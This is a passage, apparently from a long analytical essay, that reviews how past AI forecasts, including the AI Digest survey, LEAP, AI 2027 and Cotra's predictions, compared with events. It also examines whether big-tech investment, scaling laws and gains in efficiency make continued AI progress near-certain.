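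Outdated starting values also affected forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. The organisers took several weeks to update the reference figures, and some people who gave low forecasts were still reasoning from 55% when o3 had already reached 71.7%. On FrontierMath, the starting figure of 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, but Epoch AI's tests decided the final score and never put o3 above 18.7%. A forecaster who extended a line from 24% therefore started too high.

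An outdated baseline accounts for roughly two fifths of the shortfall in the median revenue forecast. The survey page gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total was about $6.4 billion by the end of the year. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the stated baseline, and the same growth from the correct one would have given about $22 billion. The rest of the shortfall arose because revenue rose by a factor of about 4.8 in a year, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

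Ajeya Cotra, who built the 2020 model with the 2050 median, finished third in this survey but made the same mistake. She reports in Planned Obsolescence that she predicted $17 billion in revenue, apparently by multiplying the figure on the page by the growth she expected. She was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and far too pessimistic about revenue. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that AI does well on tests but disappoints in practice.

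### The expert panel overtaken within a year

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, began publishing forecasts in 2025. Its 339 experts forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and effects every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, a few months after publishing an article that argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026, he compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what had happened.

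| Question | Panel's forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion, for "frontier revenue" | $100 billion by July 2026 |

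Todd had expected FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030, so even one of the panel's more bullish members was more than three years late. The direction of these errors is clear, but two of the figures are uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute reported 33% for LiveCodeBench Pro, well below Todd's 53%. The changing set of problems may explain the difference, and the samples are tiny. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had 15 problems, so a model needed to solve only five to score 33%. The three-hour time horizon is also uncertain, because the longest 80% horizon published in April 2026 was an hour and a half. Todd may have dated the three-hour mark by the release of a model that METR measured later.

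By Todd's own count, the outcomes of three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and in the other two cases progress was much faster than he had forecast. Like almost everyone, he also failed to foresee AI's run of mathematical discoveries. His main explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

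According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This ranking is useful, but it rests on 18 months in which AI progressed unusually fast. Over such a period, the most bullish group will usually look wisest, whether or not it had better reasons, just as the less bullish group looked wiser on hydrogen.

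The usual order was reversed on one of the panel's questions, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares people's and machines' predictions. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* instead extrapolated the trend in scores and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

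The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. It reports in *Not So Fast* that language models have not equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. Matching superforecasters is also easier than beating them. But if the institute is right, all three groups probably expected too long a wait, and the group with the most to lose was the closest.

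### Measuring how far behind schedule a story is

A forecaster can also write out a whole sequence of events and later compare its pace with that of real events. The AI Futures Project did this in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The scenario followed the path its authors considered most likely, which was faster than the middle of their range of estimates.

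*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, estimates a pace for each measurable prediction in the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are moving half as fast as predicted. The overall pace was about 65%. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was especially slow. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June, but its annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

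That 65% comes from averaging first within categories such as benchmarks and revenue, then across them. Weighting the 15 predictions equally gives 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors preferred the lower figure to keep computing power from counting for so much, which is reasonable, but a critic could defend the higher one.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Progress may have sped up, but the project had also removed some old predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. Progress on SWE-bench Verified had been among the slowest, so dropping it may explain part of the rise. Revenue went well above the scenario's forecast of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion.

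Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, and it deserves credit for that because many people would have called it extreme when it came out. But the first 16 months of its story were easier to predict than the rest. Its most important claim is that AI will automate AI research and then improve explosively, and a forecaster could be right about revenue and benchmarks in 2025 but completely wrong about that claim.

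The longest-running set of short-range forecasts has a more modest record. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses among its 69 graded predictions, a success rate of 48% if only full hits count. The predictions had no stated probabilities, so nobody can say whether 48% is good. It would be excellent for events the forecasters considered 20% likely and poor for events they thought almost certain.

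Their misses are still informative, because many predicted the right trend but the wrong date. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. They marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

Cotra's predictions for 2026 are easier to judge because she gave numbers. In January she expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of perhaps 40. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $110 billion in annualised revenue, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. She also chose five tasks she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by December, and five harder ones she put at about 20%.

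By early March the time-horizon forecast already looked too low. In August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra went through the ten tasks with help from two AI models. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at that year's mathematical olympiad, and it had probably produced a passable visual novel (a simple game built around a branching story). She was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party, and thought it likely to make a coherent four-minute film by December. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably managed only the publishable mathematics paper, since it had found the proofs but still explained them badly. It was nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

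Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities may still prove well calibrated. If they are, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and by August it had completed roughly three and one. Ten tasks are too few to distinguish an accurate forecaster from one who expects slightly slower progress than actually occurs.

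### What company leaders said

Company leaders were the only group Todd found too optimistic, and he thinks their error was small. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

The best-known example comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said that the world was "three to six months" from a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that within a year AI might be writing essentially all of it. The first deadline fell in September 2025, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant.

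In October 2025 Amodei said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. He was judging his own forecast, and outsiders had no way to check. As a claim about software in general, the prediction was almost certainly wrong. In April 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in the company's own projects, and most firms were unlikely to be far ahead of Microsoft.

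Even where AI does write most of the code, programmers may not save much time, because they still have to specify the work and check it. A randomised trial by METR found that open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The AI Futures Project cites surveys of Anthropic's staff. In September 2025, the month of Amodei's deadline, some of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool reported working only 1.25 times as fast with it. By April 2026 the figure was about four times. These are employees' own estimates and may be too high, but the size of the rise suggests that the change Amodei described did arrive in at least one company, and that its practical benefits came several months after his deadline.

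Other claims are too vague to score. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon". In an interview, the economist Tyler Cowen predicted billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AI within about two and a half years, and Altman thought it could happen sooner. A related LEAP question is about whether there will be three companies with five or fewer full-time employees, each worth at least $10 billion. The median expert gives that a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. These forecasts don't contradict Altman's, because the LEAP question sets a much higher bar.

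Leaders of AI companies have an incentive to be optimistic, because optimism helps them attract investors, customers and staff. They also see models before anyone else. Either could make their forecast dates earlier than other people's, and outsiders can't easily tell which is responsible. The incentive is a reason to discount their forecasts, though people who dismissed them entirely did worse than people who accepted them but added a delay. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict AI's mathematical breakthroughs, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

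Todd's rule still leaves a wide margin. If something forecast to take six months takes 18, the delay matters a lot to a manager who has stopped hiring programmers, though it may not matter to someone thinking about the 2030s.

### Ranges that were too narrow in both directions

Most of the errors so far have been forecasts that were too low or too late. A forecaster can correct this bias by shifting the whole forecast. Overconfidence is a separate fault, in which the range is too narrow wherever it is centred. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, found a way to detect overconfidence before knowing any of the answers.

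In November 2024, Carlini invited readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* to answer 30 questions about 2027 and 2030. For most questions, readers were to give a range they were 90% sure would contain the true answer. One question was what percentage of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Readers who had no idea could have answered 0% to 100% and been certain of being right.

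Carlini (2025) compared readers' 90% confidence ranges for a question about 2027 and found that no possible result fell inside more than half of them. At least half of the readers will therefore be wrong on that question, when only a tenth should be. Some set the top of their range below the halfway mark, which Carlini thinks the best systems had probably already passed when the questions went out.

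Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the exercise, among people who expected AGI to put everyone out of work and people who thought language models would never be useful. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI lab would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Another reader, whom Carlini admired, gave a range of $2 billion to $20 trillion. Moving every forecast earlier would have helped the sceptics on some questions but left the ranges just as narrow.

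The AI Digest survey is more encouraging. Participants could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges did, which is close to the 80% it should be. On revenue, only 58% did. But fewer than four in ten respondents gave a usable range, and those who did may be more careful than the rest. They were also forecasting only one year ahead, while Carlini's readers were forecasting at least two.

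### Many surveys, one stretch of history

These exercises share much of their evidence, so their combined results don't show that forecasters always underestimate AI. FrontierMath appears in both the AI Digest survey and LEAP, SWE-bench Verified appears in both the AI Digest survey and *AI 2027*, and almost all of the exercises use the revenue of the same few companies. Had AI progress stalled in 2025, most of these forecasts would have been too optimistic, and a reviewer could have concluded just as confidently that forecasters overestimate AI.

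The choice of questions also affects how forecasts fare. People tend to write questions about benchmarks on which scores are low but rising, because a test that no model can begin to solve, or that every model has mastered, makes a dull question. Scores on these benchmarks are also the most likely to jump suddenly. Tests also favour work that someone can specify and mark automatically. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems are much tidier than real AI research, with quick feedback and few things happening at once. Cotra makes a similar point about her own ten tasks, which she chose partly because they were easy to describe. AI did best in mathematics, where proofs can be checked, and worst at the wedding task, which involved a hundred people who could change their minds.

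Forecasts about society have been less reliable. The bullish crowd in the AI Digest survey expected public concern about technology to rise roughly seven to nine times as much as it did, depending on the baseline. *AI 2027* also made its largest measured error in forecasting public attention, although the forecasters suspect they chose a poor survey question to track it. They also expected China to merge its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had. The State of AI Report's predictions score 75% on what companies will do and 38% on geopolitics, counting partial successes as half, but the second figure comes from only four predictions.

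Forecasters got one social question right. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This is only weak evidence of skill, because someone who always predicted no change would also have been right.

A good short-term record also doesn't show who is right about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the scored questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the century would be. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected them later. The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters put the chance of that at 1% and the experts at 9%.

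## The argument that investment makes continued progress near-certain

Forecasters who underestimated AI after 2022 may have focused too much on what existing systems could do and overlooked how much companies were spending on the next ones. The argument from investment is that companies have committed money to chips and data centres, most of those chips will arrive, and AI developers will use them for larger training runs and more experiments. Larger runs have produced better models for years, and experiments lead to better methods, so AI should keep improving for at least as long as the chips keep coming.

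This is a claim that investment causes progress, which makes it stronger than the RAND review's point that investment is evidence of future progress because informed people stand to lose if they are wrong. The RAND review's point depends on the investors' judgement, whereas chips can train models even if the investors never get their money back.

### From money to chips

Four companies account for much of the spending. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, or as much as $740 billion in total. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts their 2025 total at about $410 billion.

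Commitments for later years are larger still. By late October 2026, those four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Much of that money will not be spent on chips, because the total includes buildings, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items.

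Computing supply a year or two ahead is fairly predictable because companies have to order so early. A chip that will be running in late 2027 needs factory capacity, a building and an electricity connection, and someone has to reserve or start building most of that in 2026. A buyer who cancels may still owe much of the money, and other firms may want the chips. Supply can't far exceed the orders either. AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones, according to Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, March 2025, updated October 2026). Todd estimates that the total compute available for training and running AI is growing threefold a year.

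Rough arithmetic gives a similar figure. The four companies' spending rose about 1.8-fold in a year. Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute has historically fallen by around 30% a year, so a dollar buys about 1.43 times as much each year. Multiplied together, these figures imply that the compute companies buy grows roughly 2.6-fold a year. The estimate is crude, since not all of the money goes on AI chips, and the price of compute rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. But that rise suggests customers wanted more compute than they could get, so the new chips are unlikely to go unused.

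More chips don't necessarily mean larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the operating supply at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. These developers could therefore increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by renting a larger share of it. They also split their compute between training, experiments and serving customers, and outsiders rarely see how. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among the things the public should be able to track.

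### What a scaling law promises

The best evidence that more compute gives a better model is a regularity known as a scaling law. Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, teaches it to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. As developers add compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve:

loss = E + a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute and E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, since no model can predict text perfectly. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to completed training runs.

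Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.1. Ten times as much compute then cuts the removable error by about 21%, since 10^(−0.1) is about 0.79. The next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 21%. Halving the removable error takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much compute. If one training run costs $10 million, three tenfold increases in compute bring the cost to $10 billion, assuming that chips get no cheaper.

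Optimists point out that this equation describes a smooth curve, so more compute reliably helps, while sceptics point out that each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. Both are right, and the practical question is how long spending can keep multiplying.

Researchers had published scaling laws by 2020, and 80,000 Hours says that GPT-4 didn't surprise people who followed this work. But some of the early fits were wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that an influential 2020 paper advised developers to put most extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. A 2022 paper found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small models used in the original experiments. The general pattern survived, but anyone who had followed the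 2020 advice had wasted some of their compute.

A more serious limitation for a forecaster is that scaling laws predict loss, while people mostly want to know about abilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different text, and the index scores come from different test set-ups, so small gaps mean little, but the 12-point gap between the two OpenAI models is harder to dismiss.

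Loss can also improve much faster than measured ability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed set of text from the company's codebase. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Radar Digital reports that measures of capability showed no matching acceleration, and that researchers don't agree on why.

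### Four ways to turn compute into ability

In March 2025, Todd argued that four drivers of progress, including pretraining, would all keep working until at least 2028.

Pretraining was the most familiar driver of progress. If the trends Todd describes in 80,000 Hours continue, developers could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4 by about 2028, a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Anthropic's chief executive projected that a model of that size would cost about $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could pay out of a year's profits.

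Reinforcement learning was newer and much cheaper. A developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics puzzles, and adjusts it to reason more in the ways that led to correct answers. OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-4o into o1, which scored 70% on a set of difficult science questions, about as well as people with PhDs in the relevant fields. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million of compute on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, so developers had room to spend much more.

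Developers can also let a model compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as the company let it compute for up to 100 times as long as usual. The last driver was agent software, which gives a model memory and tools so that it can carry out a long task. Small gains in reliability at each step greatly raise the chance of completing such a task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time (0.9^20), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 82% of the time.

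Todd's forecast has held up so far. Models kept improving through 2026, on some tests much faster than he expected, but not all the drivers of that progress kept their pace. He now says pretraining growth has slowed somewhat because developers found better uses for their compute. Reinforcement learning has gone from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to more than half. It can no longer grow much faster than the total, so developers can no longer multiply it a thousandfold at little cost.

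Spending alone would also have been a poor guide to the timing of recent gains. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Compute had already been growing steeply for years, so a forecaster who looked only at budgets would have had no particular reason to expect a speedup in 2024.

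Todd answers that a new driver has appeared every year or two because researchers notice when a method's gains are running out and look for another. That explanation is plausible, and expecting new drivers has been right so far. Still, companies can't buy the next driver the way they buy chips. Todd expects major further gains unless there is an agreed slowdown or a severe economic disruption, but says nobody knows how large they will be.

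### Splitting the growth between compute and better methods

To see what money buys, a forecaster has to separate the two parts of effective compute: training compute itself, and the gain from better methods and data. Assume that training compute grows fourfold a year, close to the 4.1-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. Assume also that better methods and data make each unit of compute go six times as far every year. The two gains multiply, so effective compute grows 24-fold. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to give each part a share:

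log 24 = log 4 + log 6

compute's share = log 4 / log 24 ≈ 1.39 / 3.18 ≈ 44%

Counting in doublings gives the same answer. A fourfold increase is two doublings, about 44% of the roughly 4.6 doublings in a 24-fold increase. Better methods and data account for the other 56%.

Other estimates give very different splits. 80,000 Hours uses fourfold growth in training compute and threefold growth in efficiency. Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency growth, including the later stages of training, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The last three rows of the table combine Epoch AI's range with Todd's newer figure of threefold growth in total compute.

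| Estimates | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4× | 6× | 24× | 44% |
| 80,000 Hours | 4× | 3× | 12× | 56% |
| Todd's compute, Epoch AI's best guess | 3× | 10× | 30× | 32% |
| Todd's compute, Epoch AI's low end | 3× | 2× | 6× | 61% |
| Todd's compute, Epoch AI's high end | 3× | 50× | 150× | 22% |

Compute might therefore account for between about a fifth and three fifths of the growth. Almost all of that range comes from the efficiency column, which nobody can estimate from an order book. The Epoch AI estimate includes the caveat that it might change with the day and what its writer had for breakfast.

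### Kaplan's figures, and what else money buys

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on 4 December 2026 that seem to count against the argument from investment. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. He reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

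Outsiders had generally assumed the training runs were larger. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. He roughly halved his estimate of the hardware behind them in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. If even close observers misjudge how much compute went into a model, published trends in training compute, including the fourfold figure in the worked example, are less reliable than they look.

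However, one of the year's most striking advances, Anthropic's Mythos, may have come from scale. Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, including Mythos, may have used more than 10^26 operations. Mythos was well ahead of the trend on a composite of benchmarks, and 80,000 Hours says the leading explanation is an unusually large pretraining run. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large.

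Anthropic may also be unusual. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in believing this.

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that money buys more than the final training run. Researchers find better methods by trying ideas, most of which fail, and every trial uses compute. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer could keep its final runs at the same size for years and still spend more each year on the experiments behind them.

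Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process, which he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling a company's research compute while keeping the same staff multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.45, an increase of about 37%. Doubling only the research labour increases the rate by about 46%, and doubling both doubles it. Money therefore matters in this model even if every gain in ability comes from better algorithms. Tadepalli applies the model to a dispute about how far AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, and argues that compute deserves more of the credit. The exponents are assumptions, though he says his main result doesn't depend on the exact equation.

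Money also buys data. Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on it, including the simulated tasks they use for reinforcement learning. This fits Kaplan's account, since estimates of algorithmic progress usually include the gains from better data.

The reply makes the argument harder to test. If investment includes spending on experiments, data and staff as well as on training runs, then almost any advance at a rich company counts as a result of investment. Researchers have fitted scaling laws to many training runs, but they have nothing nearly as good for predicting how many useful ideas a research budget will produce.

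### Better data, and methods that need scale

Two groups have tried to find out where the efficiency gains came from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public model recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on many combinations, such as an old recipe with new data, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by software trained to recognise useful text.

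At 10^19 operations, the largest scale Patel and Han tried, newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data, but because the gains multiply, comparing their logarithms is fairer. By that measure, data supplied about 66% of the improvement, nearly twice as much as recipes. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent.

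This is good evidence about small models, but 10^19 is ten million times smaller than 10^26. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to also learn from mediocre text. They also think their measure understates the benefit of the newer recipes. Much of the research on model design went into keeping very large training runs from failing, and a small run can't show that benefit. Their experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the recent progress.

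The combined gain is surprisingly small, at about 44-fold (12 times 3.7) over six years. That is roughly 1.9-fold a year, slightly below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Private data and the later stages of training probably explain some of the difference. Improvements that only help at large scale may explain another part.

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of this when they tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent innovations from small models one at a time, but this explained less than a tenfold gain. They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design, which processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding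 level.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the largest models of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Measured in logarithms, 88% of it came from two changes, the move to transformers and the corrected balance between model size and data. If that's right, much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries was these two becoming more valuable as compute grew. The split into 44% and 56% would then understate compute's contribution, because measured progress in algorithms would also have been slower without larger training runs.

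That would help the argument from investment, but the evidence is thin. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and the main result extrapolates from them by a factor of 100,000. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

The size of the effect also depends on the time between measurements. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations and another the next year with 3 × 10^25. Matching the newer model with the old methods would take 10^26 operations, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. At the first year's scale, the same methods might be only 2.5 times as efficient. The extra compute inflates the estimate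 a little over a single year, but it could inflate it enormously over a decade like the one Gundlach and colleagues studied.

### Where the near-certainty stops

It is near-certain that investment will produce more chips, at least for the next year or two. It is nearly as certain that AI will improve at least somewhat over the same period, because developers will have several times more compute, several ways to use it, and a long record of getting improvements from added compute. Forecasters can only infer how much AI will improve and whether any particular ability will arrive.

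Todd's and Epoch AI's figures show how quickly the uncertainty grows. Suppose a forecaster knew that compute would triple in each of the next two years, for a ninefold increase. Effective compute would grow 36-fold if efficiency improved twofold a year, and 22,500-fold if efficiency improved fiftyfold a year. The forecaster would still have to predict what a model with that much effective compute could do, and no scaling law predicts this for a task such as running a company's accounts or designing a drug.

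## What could break the link between spending and progress

The argument from investment fails if the money stops, if it can't buy enough working chips, if research yields less per dollar, or if governments hold developers back. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that compute, data, hardware and energy can keep growing to 2030. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and supply bottlenecks among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. These would take effect at very different speeds, so a risk that hardly matters for a forecast about 2027 may be the most important one for a forecast about 2032.

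### Running out of money

For most of the boom, the largest technology companies could pay for data centres out of their own earnings. Epoch AI compared capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Since early 2023, spending had grown about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. Epoch AI projected that spending would catch up with cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

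Capital spending exceeded operating cash flow at Alphabet and Meta sooner than the companies' own trends implied. Epoch AI projected that this would happen in early 2027 for Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) was already minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and minus $9.1 billion in the third. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta's also turned negative in the third quarter of 2026. Single quarters are noisy, but these are large moves in the same direction.

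The companies now need outside investors. The same five had raised $255 billion in shares and debt by early June, more than twice the total for all of 2025 (Axios, *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers*, 2026). In the third quarter alone, Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). Investors have started to object. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading on the day it announced its quarterly results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled, and Meta's fell 7% after it announced its own.

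The giants do not appear close to insolvency. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the quarter, and Meta holds over $82 billion in cash and securities. Without new borrowing, Alphabet could still spend its operating cash flow, about $42 billion a quarter or roughly $170 billion a year. That is not far below the $200 billion it expects to spend in 2026, though well short of the $300 billion it plans for 2027. If Alphabet lost access to capital markets, its spending would therefore stop growing long before it stopped altogether.

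The AI labs are much more exposed. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so it spent about two dollars for each dollar it earned. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Anthropic's costs are rising even faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the same quarter and its growth at fourfold a year.

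A shortage of AI doesn't show that new chips will pay for themselves, because selling something below cost can easily create one. People who defend the spending usually reply that customers want more AI than anyone can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens (the units of text that models process) is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes Anthropic tightening usage limits at peak hours and OpenAI starting to close its video service, Sora, as demand for its coding assistant surged. Google Cloud's profit margin widened to 36.2%, so renting out computers is profitable for now, but some of the industry's biggest customers are labs that lose money.

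A bust would stop new orders first. The chips already running, the trained models and the knowledge of how to make them would remain, and cheaper computing might even help researchers who can't afford it now. After the dot-com crash, telecoms companies went bankrupt, but their fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground for later owners to use. AI chips would become outdated sooner than those cables, since newer chips overtake them within a few years. Because companies order far in advance, a crash in early 2027 would probably do more damage to the compute available in 2028 and 2029 than to 2027's models.

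Spending growth could also slow without a crash. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, analysts on average forecast that spending will rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If chips keep getting cheaper at the historical rate, the compute that companies buy would still grow about 1.4-fold a year, down from about 2.6-fold recently. But analysts have a poor record of forecasting this spending. The Next Web (2026) reports that their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

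*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that AI funding can't keep growing at its current pace unless AI is a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Companies can multiply their AI budgets many times over only once, when they start from a small base. Without that success, according to the post, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until around 2050.

### Power, chips and building time

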